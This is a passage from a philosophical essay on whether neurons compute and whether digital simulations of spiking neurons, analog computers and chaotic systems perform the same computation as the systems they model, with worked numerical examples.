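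Piccinini disagrees with Maley on some details but accepts Maley's main conclusion, given Maley's definition of "analog". To that extent, their dispute is about what the word means. Both think that neurons compute, but not digitally, and not by processing continuous signals as an electronic integrator does. But Maley holds that computation requires representation and Piccinini does not, so they would disagree about whether a spiking process that followed a rule but represented nothing was computing.

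How many neurons fit Maley's definition is also an empirical question, because the definition requires the representing quantity to rise or fall steadily with what it represents. The moth's neurons fit well. Place cells in the hippocampus fit less clearly. Each fires most when the animal is at a particular spot and less on either side of it, so its firing rate does not rise steadily with the animal's position, though one could say that it represents closeness to the spot. Maley grants that neural computation might be neither digital nor analog but "something else entirely".

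### Whether mechanisms decide what the brain computes

Serban (2014), in *Towards Explanatory Pluralism in Cognitive Science*, criticizes the framework behind the argument. Piccinini and Bahar treat computational explanations as a kind of mechanistic explanation, so explaining what the brain computes involves identifying the neural parts that perform the computation. Serban argues that cognitive science properly uses several kinds of explanation and that computational models are relatively independent of mechanisms. The paper also discusses canonical neural computations, which are operations that neuroscientists find in many different circuits. In normalization, for instance, a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Knowing this can explain why a visual neuron responds less to a pattern when other patterns surround it, even if nobody knows which cells or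 chemicals do the dividing.

Serban seems to be right that such explanations are useful before anyone has found the mechanism. But their usefulness does not show that spikes are digits or that firing rates are continuous variables, so it does not affect step 4. It does challenge the further idea that the type of signal determines which computation matters for explaining cognition. If normalization is the right explanation whether the signals are spikes or smooth voltages, we learn less about cognition from calling neural computation *sui generis* than Piccinini and Bahar suppose.

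### What follows for theories of cognition

Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation needs its own mathematical theories, and that theorists should replace or reinterpret accounts of cognition that rely on other kinds of computation. Piccinini's main target is the classical version of Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, which holds that we think by manipulating sentences in an internal code according to how their symbols are arranged, much as a computer manipulates strings of digits. If the brain has no digits, it has no such code. Piccinini accepts that some neural representations, such as those involved in inner speech, work in a language-like way, but thinks the brain encodes and processes them nondigitally.

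Defenders of the classical view sometimes reply that neuroscientists describe only the brain's hardware, while psychologists can discover its program by studying behaviour. But indefinitely many procedures can compute the same function, so a digital model might match people's answers, errors and reaction times on a reasoning task and still work quite differently from their brains. Piccinini therefore thinks that psychologists need evidence about neurons to choose between models. Serban's examples suggest that psychologists can make considerable progress without such evidence, but not that they could safely ignore it if they had it.

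When Piccinini (2011) posted a draft of the argument online, a reader named Joshua Stern objected that all Turing-complete systems, which can compute whatever a Turing machine can, have equal power. Any special neural kind of computation would then reduce to the ordinary kind. Piccinini replied that the thesis is about how natural cognition works, not how cognition could take place. The reply is fair, because two systems can compute the same function in different ways. For example, the laptop's built-in arithmetic and the wheel-by-wheel program add 47 and 38 differently but get the same sum.

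In that example, though, both processes are digital, and so is the mechanical calculator that the wheel-by-wheel program emulates. If Piccinini and Bahar are right, a laptop running a neuron model uses a digital process to track one that is not digital, however accurately it predicts the spikes. When the neuron fires at 18 milliseconds, the next cell responds partly to the time of the spike itself. The program stores that time as a string of digits, and it can take a microsecond or an hour to calculate the next cell's response.

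## What does a digital computer do when it runs a model of spiking neurons?

To see how a digital process can track a spiking one, take one of the simplest neuron models in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It reduces a cell to a single number, v, the cell's voltage above rest in millivolts. Input pushes v up and a leak pulls it back toward zero. When v reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets v to zero. Suppose that the threshold is 15 mV, and that a steady input would hold the cell at 20 mV if it never fired. The time constant, which sets how quickly v responds, is 20 ms. Between spikes, v then obeys

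20 dv/dt = 20 − v.

This equation has an exact solution. The gap between v and 20 mV shrinks exponentially, so v(t) = 20(1 − e^(−t/20)). The neuron fires when the gap has fallen from 20 mV to 5 mV, a quarter of its original size, which happens at t = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 ms.

Detailed neuron models usually have no such solution, so programs advance them in small steps. The simplest way, Euler's method, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the step, h, and adds the result to v:

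new v = v + (h/20)(20 − v).

### Numerals, a comparison and a list of spikes

With steps of 5 ms, the program calculates these values:

| Simulated time | Calculated v (mV) | The same number in binary | Exact v (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 ms | 5 | 101 | 4.42 |
| 10 ms | 8.75 | 1000.11 | 7.87 |
| 15 ms | 11.5625 | 1011.1001 | 10.55 |
| 20 ms | 13.671875 | 1101.101011 | 12.64 |
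| 25 ms | 15.25390625 | 1111.01000001 | 14.27 |

The calculated v first exceeds the threshold at 25 ms, so the program records a spike 2.7 ms too early. Euler's method overestimates v because it uses the rate of change at the start of each step for the whole step, while the actual rate falls as v approaches 20.

The binary column comes closest to what is physically in the laptop. Memory holds each number as a row of high and low voltages in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. For example, 5 is 1.01 × 2². A double-precision number has 64 bits, one for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits after the point. At each step the processor fetches the numeral for v, does the arithmetic and stores the new numeral. It then compares v with 15 and, if v has reached 15, adds an entry such as "neuron 1, 25 ms" to a list and overwrites v with zero. Simulated time is a numeral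 too, and the program adds 5 to it at every step.

Between 20 and 25 ms of simulated time, some of the laptop's memory cells switch from low to high voltage and others from high to low, but no voltage in the laptop climbs toward a threshold as the neuron's does. The laptop records the spike as an entry in a list. Whether handling such entries could still amount to the neurons' own computation is a separate question.

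Smaller steps bring the recorded time closer to the exact one. NEST's *Integrating neural models using exact integration*, part of the documentation for a widely used simulator of spiking networks, describes a way to avoid Euler's error altogether in simple models. Here the gap shrinks by the same factor, e^(−h/20), in every step, so the program can calculate that factor once and multiply by it each time. The results for the first spike are:

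| Step | Euler's method | Exact update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 25 ms | 30 ms |
| 1 ms | 28 ms | 28 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 27.7 ms | 27.8 ms |

The exact update still gives the wrong spike time because the program checks the threshold only at the end of each step. According to NEST's *Simulation behavior*, the simulator uses steps of 0.1 ms by default and dates a spike to the end of the step in which v crossed the threshold. Some of its models are more accurate because they calculate when the crossing occurred within the step. NEST's *Simulations with precise spike times* explains that these models represent a spike by a whole number for the step and a double-precision offset. Our spike would be step 278 with an offset of 0.07 ms.

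### Clocks, queues and taking turns

In *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues call the procedure described so far clock-driven, because the program updates every neuron at every step of a simulated clock. When a neuron spikes, the program looks up its connections and adds each connection's strength to a store of future input for the receiving neuron. With 0.1 ms steps, an input that takes 1.5 ms to arrive goes into the slot 15 steps ahead. Much of the program's work is updating silent neurons. If each neuron fires once a second and has 10,000 synapses, a simulated second requires 10,000 updates per neuron to deliver 10,000 inputs, and an update usually takes more computation than a delivery.

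An event-driven program moves from one event to the next instead of advancing in fixed ticks. It uses the exact solution to schedule our neuron's spike for 27.7 ms and does nothing to the neuron until then, unless an input arrives. If an input at 10 ms raises v by 2 mV, from 7.87 to 9.87, the program recalculates and reschedules the spike for 24.1 ms. In a network, every scheduled spike except the earliest may still change, so the program carries out that one, updates the neurons it reaches, reschedules their spikes and looks for the next. *SparseProp* (2023) speeds up the search with a priority queue, a data structure that lets the program find the earliest spike without checking every neuron. Exact event-driven simulation requires a formula for a neuron's future state, which the more biologically detailed Hodgkin–Huxley models lack.

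Real neurons all change at once, but a processor can update thousands of simulated ones in turn. Since every signal takes some minimum time to arrive, no neuron can affect another within that time. The simulator NEST uses this to update one neuron through the whole interval before starting on the next. With a minimum delay of 1.5 ms, the processor calculates the first neuron's state at 1.5 ms and only then the second neuron's state at 0.1 ms. The order of events in the machine therefore differs from the order in the model, but this does not affect the result.

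Large simulations also divide the neurons among processors. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The model was spread over 5,888 processor cores, about 13 neurons to a core, on chips designed mainly for machine learning. In each 0.1 ms step, the cores update their neurons, list the identity numbers of those that spiked, exchange these lists, and add up the resulting inputs. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, so each step took about 4.4 microseconds.

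### When small errors matter

In the 5 ms run, the error comes entirely from the step size. Each step divides by four, which only shifts the binary point, so the computer never has to round. With 1 ms steps, it multiplies by 1/20, which has no finite binary form, but double precision keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, so the rounding doesn't move the spike. If the neuron keeps firing and resetting, the step-size error makes the 5 ms Euler run produce 40 spikes a second instead of 36.

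Small errors also decay in a leaky neuron. If two runs differ by 1 mV and receive the same input, the difference shrinks to 0.37 mV after 20 ms, provided neither run fires. Brette and colleagues gave a neuron with the same time constant a fixed pattern of irregular input, and compared an event-driven simulation with clock-driven ones using steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms. Strong input let small differences build up until spikes came late, disappeared or appeared where there had been none. Over long periods, the neuron's firing statistics hardly changed. But in a network of 225 such neurons, the choice of method could delay, remove or create moments when most of the cells fired together.

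The errors were more serious when synapses could learn. In many models, a synapse strengthens if its input comes just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it comes just after. Suppose three inputs arrive within one time step and the second is enough to make the neuron fire. A clock-driven program may treat the inputs as simultaneous and strengthen all three synapses, while an exact calculation would weaken the third. After many such events, the two methods can produce networks that have learned different things.

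A simulation of a chaotic system soon drifts away from the original, so scientists usually calculate long-run averages instead of the exact course of events. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, showed that these averages can also be wrong. They studied a simple chaotic rule called the generalized Bernoulli map, which multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant β and keeps only the fractional part.

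When β is 2, the true sequence from almost any starting number spreads evenly over the interval, so its average is 1/2. The computer stores each number in binary, where doubling moves the digits one place to the left. The rule then deletes any digit that has crossed the point, and the computer fills the empty place on the right with a zero. A single-precision number has 23 stored digits after the point, so a typical starting number becomes zero after about two dozen steps and stays there, which makes the computed average 0.

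Other values of β give errors that are harder to notice. Boghosian and colleagues followed each of the roughly one billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 until it entered a repeating cycle. They used these cycles to calculate the averages the computer would give if it ran forever from every possible start. The error in the averages of x and its powers up to the hundredth reached about 2.5% when β was 5/4, 7.5% when it was 3/2, and 14% when it was 4/3. For 3/2 the computer had only ten cycles, the longest of 11,050 steps, while the true map has cycles of every length from three upward. The errors were much smaller when β was an odd whole number. They argue that adding more digits would not solve the problem, because any finite set of numbers leaves out most of the true cycles.

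Defenders of such simulations often cite the shadowing lemma, a theorem that, for certain chaotic systems, a computed sequence stays close to some true one. Boghosian and colleagues reply that this true sequence may be very unusual. The doubling sequence that ends at zero is a true sequence of the map, but almost no others behave like it.

### Chaos in noisy brains

The science writer Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, uses this 2019 result to question whether digital computers could reproduce a mind, on the assumption that consciousness might depend on the exact dynamics of an analogue brain. The result is about statistics, so it is not enough to reply that brains are noisy and a simulation therefore needs only the right statistics, not the right sequence of spikes.

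Noise does help in another way. Suppose a coin toss, instead of a zero, fills the empty place on the right at each step of the doubling map. After two dozen steps the stored number is a record of the latest tosses. Every value is equally likely, and the average is 1/2, apart from a tiny rounding error. The original program failed because the map's future depended on digits that the computer did not have. In a noisy system, fresh noise soon swamps those digits, so losing them matters much less.

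A simulator generates its noise with a deterministic program, so the noise is not truly random. NEST gives identical results each time a user runs the same script with the same seed, the number that starts the generator. One of its generators takes 2^19937 − 1 steps to repeat, so short cycles are not a concern. NEST's documentation still recommends checking results with a different generator, in case hidden patterns in the numbers interact with the model.

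Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, tested stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. When β was the golden ratio, about 1.618, the error after 10,000 steps at single precision was about 165 times smaller than with ordinary rounding. With only 11 significant binary digits, stochastic rounding made the error 2.4 times larger. For another chaotic map, they found that the average was most accurate after 95 steps, when its error was about a two-hundredth of the long-run error. Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that systems with many variables may fare better because the computer has vastly more states to move through. If so, a network of 77,169 neurons would be less prone to these errors than a map with one variable, but nobody has shown that brain simulations are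 safe from them.

Schöfmann and colleagues checked their cortical model against NEST by comparing firing rates, correlations and the intervals between spikes. The model passed even with synaptic strengths stored in 16 bits instead of 32. This is encouraging because NEST uses double precision, according to *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of simulations of the same cortical model. But two digital simulators might share an error, so agreement with recordings from real tissue would be stronger evidence. For now, the 2019 result is a good reason to test long brain simulations carefully, but only weak evidence that they must fail.

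### The Church–Turing fallacy

The equation for our neuron also describes how a cold drink warms up. Suppose a drink comes out of the fridge 20 degrees colder than the room and warms up with a time constant of 20 minutes. It will be 15 degrees warmer after 27.7 minutes. We can use the same program to predict this by reading milliseconds as minutes and millivolts as degrees, but hardly anyone would say that the drink computes its temperature.

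People who make this kind of inference about brains commit the Church–Turing fallacy. They conclude that brains compute from the claim that a Turing machine can simulate a brain, or from the Church–Turing thesis itself. Piccinini traces part of the confusion to the word "simulate", which can mean replication, as when one Turing machine reproduces every step of another, or approximation, as when a program forecasts the weather. The wheel-by-wheel program replicates the adding machine's moves without error. The neuron program only approximates the neuron, so it can put the spike at 25, 28 or 27.7 ms. The Church–Turing thesis is about functions that are already computable, so it doesn't determine how well a program can approximate a neuron or a drink.

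Some philosophers try to fill the gap with a thesis about physical systems. Piccinini distinguishes two versions:

- The modest thesis says that whatever a physical *computing* mechanism computes, a Turing machine can compute.
- The bold thesis says that a Turing machine can compute the functions that describe the behavior of *any* physical system.

The modest thesis is plausible, but it applies to brains only if they compute, which is the point in dispute. The bold thesis covers brains, but Piccinini argues that it is false. No Turing machine can generate the outcomes of a truly random process. Even a predictable physical system normally has quantities that vary continuously, while a Turing machine works on strings of separate symbols. Attempts to extend the theory of computation to continuous quantities also admit functions that no Turing machine can compute. Finally, a thesis that covers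 stomachs and cold drinks as well as brains could not explain what is special about thinking. This last objection seems the most important, because it would still apply if someone revised the bold thesis to meet the others.

In practice, scientists rely on approximation, and Piccinini describes two methods. One starts from equations and calculates successive states, as Euler's method does. The other uses a cellular automaton and needs no equations. For instance, a programmer could divide a sheet of brain tissue into squares that are resting, firing or recovering, and make a resting square fire whenever a neighbour has just fired. The claim that every physical system can be approximated in these ways is trivially true if any match will do, but random and chaotic systems are counterexamples if the match must be close.

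The fallacy is still common. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, describes a naive argument that infers from the mathematical thesis that the mind is a computational system, without stating a physical thesis. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) criticises a more careful argument, based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. It objects that simulating a brain this way would require the initial quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings. This is a serious obstacle to a perfect simulation, but a neuron model tracks voltages instead of particles and may still be accurate enough.

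Even if digital computers could never simulate a brain accurately, the brain might still compute, perhaps in a way that no Turing machine can match. If neuroscientists establish that neurons compute ordinary computable functions, the Church–Turing thesis implies that some program could compute the same functions, but not that an existing neuron model is that program.

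## If a digital computer emulates an analog computer, is it doing analog computation?

We know that analog computers compute, and how they work, because engineers built them. They don't operate on strings of digits, so a laptop that simulates one is using a digital process to model a nondigital computation. The same may be true when a laptop simulates neurons.

### Two integrators in a loop

Vannevar Bush's differential analyzer of 1931 solved differential equations with turning disks and shafts. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) describes a simplified version of its main component, the integrator. A horizontal disk turns at a constant speed, and a small upright disk rolls on its surface. The small disk turns faster the farther it is from the centre of the large one, and doesn't turn at all at the centre. If its distance from the centre follows the value of a function,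 the number of turns it has made gives the area under the function's curve so far.

Electronic analog computers do the same job with voltages. Their integrator is an amplifier with a capacitor connecting its output back to its input. Charge builds up on the capacitor as current flows in, so the output voltage reflects the accumulated input, with the sign reversed.

Take the equation y'' = −y, which describes a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. The further the weight is from its resting position, the harder the spring pulls it back. To solve the equation, an operator wires the machine as follows:

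1. A voltage equal to y'' goes into the first integrator, which puts out −y'.
2. The second integrator turns −y' into y.
3. An inverter turns y into −y.
4. Since the equation makes −y equal to y'', a wire from the inverter back to the first integrator supplies the voltage needed in step 1.

The operator sets y to 1 volt and y' to zero, then releases both integrators. The voltage y follows the cosine of time, swinging from 1 to −1 and back every 2π (about 6.3) seconds. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes machines whose integrators run 100 to 10,000 times faster, which would shorten the cycle to between 63 and 0.63 milliseconds. All the machine's parts operate at once, without a list of instructions, and the voltage at any moment is the solution for that moment.

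### The same equation in steps of 0.1

A program using Euler's method stores y and its rate of change, v, and repeats two updates:

new y = y + 0.1v,  new v = v − 0.1y.

Starting from y = 1 and v = 0, the first step leaves y at 1 and changes v to −0.1. In the true solution y² + v² always equals 1, but this step raises it to 1.01, and every later step multiplies it by another 1.01. After one cycle, which takes about 63 steps, the swing has grown by 37%. After ten cycles it is almost 23 times too large. If the program instead updates v first and uses the new v to update y, then y never rises above 1.002.

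The analog machine has no steps, so it avoids this error, but its components are imperfect. No two capacitors are exactly alike, temperature changes make circuits drift, and thermal noise accumulates. When Ulmann and colleagues simulated a vibrating string on an analog computer, the error stayed within 6% of the string's amplitude for the first period, then grew over twenty periods as the machine slipped out of phase with a digital reference solution. The energy and chip area needed for better precision can grow exponentially with the number of accurate bits. Engineers often managed without that precision. *The California Institute of Technology Electric Analog Computer* (1949) put the accuracy required for most engineering problems at no better than one per cent.

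### Which functions each machine can compute

Claude Shannon, who had worked as an operator of a differential analyzer, described an idealised version in 1941, the general-purpose analog computer or GPAC. It consists of units that supply constants, add, multiply and integrate. Mathematicians took several decades to get the details right, but the functions it can generate are exactly those that appear in solutions of

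y' = p(y),

where y is a list of variables and p a list of polynomials. Our oscillator fits this form if we call its two variables y₁ and y₂ and write y₁' = y₂ and y₂' = −y₁.

Pour-El (1974), in *Abstract computability and its relation to the general purpose analog computer*, characterized the functions that a general purpose analog computer (GPAC) can generate by the polynomial equations that connect them with their own derivatives. The cosine satisfies such an equation, y'' + y = 0, but the Gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, does not satisfy any. Pour-El concluded that no GPAC can generate 1/Γ(x), although a digital computer can calculate it to any desired accuracy. Rubel (1989), in *Digital simulation of analog computation and Church's thesis*, proved that a digital computer can compute the smooth (analytic) outputs of a deterministic GPAC. Rubel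 stressed that the proof covers only Shannon's idealised components, and left open whether it extends to analog machines with other parts, such as delays.

Digital computers therefore looked more powerful, but the comparison was unfair because Shannon's machine had to produce f(t) at time t, while a digital computer may take as long as it needs. The Gamma function becomes computable if we give the analog machine the same freedom. We set x as a starting value and let the machine run, and one of its variables converges to f(x). *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016), which extended this comparison to efficiency, proves that the two kinds of machine can compute the same functions of real numbers, and can compute the same ones efficiently. The proof measures an analog machine's efficiency by the length of the curve its variables trace out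 rather than by time, because anyone can shorten the time by speeding up the integrators. In our oscillator, y and y' trace a circle of length 2π in each cycle, however fast the machine runs.

An analog computer with exact voltages could in principle do more than any Turing machine, because one exact real number can hold unlimited information. But Ulmann and colleagues explain that this extra power disappears once the computation has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances, as it must in any real machine. Cristopher Moore also judges that physically realizable analog computation is probably equivalent to digital computation.

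On actual machines, it takes work to make the analog and digital versions of a network agree. In *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025), Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues trained a digital model of four connected oscillators to recognise handwritten digits, then built the same network on an analog computer with two integrators per oscillator. The analog oscillations mostly followed the digital ones. But when Carvalho and colleagues used the digital model's rule for reading an answer off the four oscillators, the two versions gave the same answer for only 28.39% of 10,000 test images. The rule relied partly on differences too small for the analog machine to reproduce, since the machine was accurate only to about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. After the researchers trained a new rule for each version on its own oscillations, the analog network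 classified 75.50% of the images correctly and the digital one 73.75%. This shows that the analog circuit had preserved the information needed for the task, in a form that could not be read with the original rule.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't settle whether the digital computer is doing analog computation. A program that looked up cosines in a stored table would give the same answers as our oscillator without integrating anything. The theorems don't require the machines to have anything in common beyond which outputs go with which inputs.

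### Volts and numerals

On the older account, analog computation requires continuous variables. A digital computer emulating an analog one would then not be doing analog computation, because its circuits treat every voltage as a 0 or a 1. Maley reaches the same conclusion for a different reason.

Maley rejects the older account because some parts of historical analog computers worked in discrete steps. One device had a rotating arm that touched a series of electrical contacts, so its output could drop straight from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1. The philosopher John Haugeland said a nearly identical device was as digital as a stack of silver dollars. Maley replies that each voltage still represented a number by its size, and that the device could feed an ordinary analog integrator directly, without the converter between voltages and numerals that a true hybrid of analog and digital needs.

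Maley's full definition has two parts. A representation of a quantity Q is analog if

- the amount of some physical property P of the representation specifies Q; and
- a larger P always means a larger Q, or always a smaller one, ignoring differences in P below some resolution r.

The resolution allows for jitter and for changes in Q too small to change P. A clock whose second hand ticks is still analog, with a resolution of one second.

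Suppose a variable y rises from 9 to 10. In an analog computer, the voltage that represents y rises in proportion. In a digital computer, y is stored in binary and changes from 1001 to 1010, so one voltage rises, one falls and two stay the same. A digital computer emulating an analog one still stores y in binary, so its computation is digital.

One could object that a physical quantity in the laptop's memory does rise with y, namely the sum of the four voltages weighted by eight, four, two and one. If 5 volts stands for a 1, this sum is 45 for nine and 50 for ten. But Maley also requires a computing mechanism to be sensitive only to the property that does the representing, and the laptop's adding circuits respond to each voltage separately, not to the weighted sum. This is a good reply, and it explains the difference better than Maley's argument elsewhere that digital computers only approximate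 analog computations and must therefore perform them differently. Two analog computers with slightly different capacitors also only approximate each other, even though they compute in the same way.

The emulator is still much more than a weather model. An engineer who wants to know how a spring will move can get the answer from either the analog machine or the laptop. The laptop really solves the equation, to within its errors, but it uses a different kind of computation than the analog machine does.

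### Integrators made of adders

The digital differential analyzer is harder to classify. According to the Computer History Museum's *Analog Computing…On Digital Machines*, engineers at Northrop Aircraft realised in 1949 that binary adders could replace the wheels and disks of a differential analyzer. The museum describes the resulting machines as digital computers that "acted like analog computers" but were more precise.

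In a simple design, each integrator keeps its current value in one register, a small store for a number, and repeatedly adds that value to a second register. Whenever the second register overflows, the integrator sends a pulse to the others. If the second register overflows at ten, ten additions produce three pulses when the value is 3 and six when it is 6.

Engineers could connect these units in the same pattern as Bush's integrators, with one for each integration in the problem. On Maley's account, that is not enough for analog computation, because the registers hold numerals. But although each pulse is all-or-none, the frequency of the pulses rises with the value in the register, so the frequency meets Maley's definition of an analog representation. The machine seems best described as a hybrid, with the overflow acting as the converter. A digital machine can therefore use some analog representation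 while imitating an analog one, if its physical signals vary in the right way. The laptop's Euler program has no such signals and only overwrites one numeral with another.

### Turing's values of pi

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also used the example of a differential analyzer to answer the objection that no machine with discrete states could mimic the nervous system, because a small error in the size of a nerve impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

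Turing granted that the two kinds of machine differ, but denied that the interrogator could exploit the difference. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a differential analyzer would type, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among these:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
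| 3.16 | 0.06 |

The average is 3.1406, and every answer is within 0.7% of π, which is realistic for a period when engineers often accepted errors of one per cent. An interrogator who asked only once would have great difficulty telling the machines apart. Repeated questions might help, because an analyzer with a badly adjusted part would tend to err in the same direction each time, while independent random choices would scatter. But a programmer could make the digital computer err consistently too, so the objection applies to Turing's particular numbers and not to the general reply.

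Turing's reply answers the objection as stated, which was about mimicking behaviour. But a computer that picks one of five stored numbers neither integrates anything nor simulates the analyzer's wheels. Turing showed that we may be unable to tell from typed answers whether a machine is continuous or discrete. This gives us no reason to think that the two machines compute in the same way, and Turing did not suggest that they do.

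### From analog computers to brains

In the history of analog computing, digital computers have solved the same problems as analog ones, as accurately as anyone needed, by a different kind of computation. If neurons compute nondigitally, a laptop running an accurate neuron model could likewise produce the same answers as the brain without computing them the same way. Matching outputs are therefore not enough evidence that the laptop performs the same computation as the neurons.

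The comparison is weaker in other respects. Engineers decided that voltage would represent y in an analog computer and that the temperature of the circuits would represent nothing. Nobody made such decisions for the brain, so researchers have to discover which of its physical properties matter. Turing's passage compares the nervous system to a differential analyzer but, as *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* points out, does not call it an analog computer. If Piccinini and Bahar are right that neural computation is *sui generis*, the nervous system is not an analog computer. A spike train is more like the pulses of a digital differential analyzer than the smooth voltage in our oscillator, and a digital machine can send pulses.

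It is also unclear how much a difference in the kind of computation would matter. The engineer modeling the spring can ignore it because either machine can calculate the spring's motion. A theory that explains thinking by which functions neurons compute could ignore it for the same reason, but a theory that explains thinking by how neurons compute them could not.

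## Is a digital simulation of spiking the same computation as the spiking?

Whether a program performs the same computation as a neuron depends partly on what has to match. The laptop's built-in arithmetic and the wheel-by-wheel adding program, for example, produce the same sums by different procedures. A small task, detecting whether two spikes arrive within 2 ms of each other, can show what might match between a neuron and a program. Neurons in the auditory system do something like this when they compare signals from the two ears to locate a sound.

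### One neuron and two programs

Suppose that each spike reaching a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron raises its voltage v by 10 mV, that the leak halves v every 2 ms, and that the threshold is 15 mV. One spike is not enough to make the neuron fire. If a second spike arrives d milliseconds after the first, v reaches

10 × 2^(−d/2) + 10.

This is 17.1 mV for a gap of 1 ms, 15 mV for 2 ms and 13.5 mV for 3 ms, so the neuron fires only if the gap is 2 ms or less.

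A timestamp program can do the same task by storing the two arrival times, subtracting the earlier from the later, and reporting a coincidence if the result is at most 2 ms. A voltage program simulates the neuron instead. It stores a numeral for v, multiplies it by about 0.966 for every 0.1 ms of simulated time, adds 10 for each incoming spike, and records an output spike when v reaches 15. Twenty multiplications halve v, so a second spike arriving up to 2 ms after the first still brings v to at least 15.

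Here is how the two programs compare with the neuron on four standards of sameness:

| What has to match | Timestamp program | Voltage program |
|---|---|---|
| The function (which outputs go with which inputs) | Matches for two spikes, but not always for three | Matches, apart from small errors |
| The algorithm (the procedure) | Differs, because it subtracts times | Matches in outline: decay, add, compare |
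| The causal roles of internal states | Differ, because a stored time does not fade | Match: the stored v rises, fades and triggers the output |
| The kind of vehicle | Differs: strings of digits | Differs: strings of digits |

Three spikes arriving 2.5 ms apart show why the range of inputs matters. The neuron's voltage reaches 14.2 mV at the second spike and 16.0 mV at the third, so it fires even though no two spikes were within 2 ms of each other. The voltage program also fires, but the timestamp program produces no output. Whether this firing is an error depends on whether the neuron's function is to detect pairs or to respond to any sufficiently rapid burst.

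We can test whether the stored v plays the same causal role as the neuron's voltage by changing each one. If an experimenter raises the neuron's voltage by 3 mV just before the second spike, the neuron fires even when the gap is 3 ms. Adding 3 to v has the same effect on the voltage program, but the timestamp program has no state that corresponds to v. The neuron and the voltage program match less closely in their algorithms, because the neuron's voltage decays continuously. If an algorithm must have separate steps, the neuron doesn't follow one.

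The voltage program is the hard case because it does well on every standard except the last, and people disagree about how much that standard matters.

### Digits that stand for spikes

Piccinini holds that a digital simulation of spiking is a different computation from the spiking itself. On this view, the vehicles and the rules for processing them determine which computation a system performs. The neuron's rule relates the spacing of incoming pulses to an outgoing pulse, whereas the processor's rules relate strings of digits to other strings of digits. The program's digits represent spikes, as a weather model's digits represent rain.

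In the comments on the blog post *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, Piccinini grants that a machine simulating another computes the same function, but says the simulating machine will typically have a different architecture and go through a different dynamical process. For example, a Dell computer can simulate an Apple without being an Apple. Anderson and Piccinini apply the same distinction to brains, holding that digital computers can simulate neural computations but that reproducing them requires neuromorphic chips.

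Joshua Stern, the reader who had objected that all Turing-complete systems have equal power, replied that a Dell actually running the simulation *is* a realization of the Apple. Since any two realizations of anything differ physically in some way, Stern saw little difference left between simulating and realizing. Stern seems right about the computers, because a program written for the Apple would run on the simulated one and give genuine results. But a Dell and an Apple both process strings of digits, so the example does not test whether a difference in vehicles matters.

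### Digital states in the role of spikes

The rival view is that the voltage program performs the neuron's computation at a higher level than the processor's. In *Two senses of medium independence* (2025), Williams recounts an example from John Haugeland, who used the term "medium independence" in the 1980s. Two people could play genuine chess with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops, but they could not play billiards that way, because billiards depends on the size, shape and texture of the balls and table. If detecting coincidences is medium independent, as chess is, a numeral can serve as a spike. An entry for a spike at 18 ms raises the stored v just as a real spike raises a real voltage. On this view, the processor handles only digits, but the virtual neuron handles spikes, in the way that the simulated adding machine turns wheels.

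Researchers often write as if a digital simulation of spiking were the same computation as the spiking. *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of Lambda-Calculus Beta-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (2026) describes a network that carries out the basic step of the lambda calculus, a formal system that computes by substituting expressions for variables. The paper attributes every computational step to "real simulated LIF neurons" (leaky integrate-and-fire neurons). The network's results matched a reference calculation in every class of test, which shows that simulated spikes can be organised to do symbolic calculation. But a laptop can do that calculation in many ways, so we can't tell from the correct answers whether it has also performed a spiking computation.

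Piccinini's own argument for neural computation seems to support this view. Piccinini argues that a rule-governed mechanism is computational if its functions can be realized in different media, and now prefers to call this "medium flexibility" because the term "medium independence" has caused confusion. Strings of digits could arguably be one of those media.

Piccinini can answer that a string of digits is a kind of vehicle, which needs a medium such as beads, wheels or transistors. This is a good answer, but it leaves open whether a machine can build one kind of vehicle out of another. The digital differential analyzer did this by using its registers to produce pulses whose frequency rose with a stored number. Those pulses physically existed, but the voltage program sends none.

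### Sheep on a hillside

Both of these views assume that neural processing is medium-independent. Chirimuuta denies this, and so denies that anything digital could do what neurons do. The argument, which is neutral on whether neural signalling is computation at all, goes roughly like this:

1. A medium-independent system needs a sharp line between the physical properties that carry its code and those that don't.
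2. Maintaining this line uses resources, and the properties on the wrong side of it carry no information.
3. So a medium-independent code never gets the most out of a physical system.
4. Brains evolved under strict limits on energy.
5. So evolution would have favoured medium-dependent signalling.

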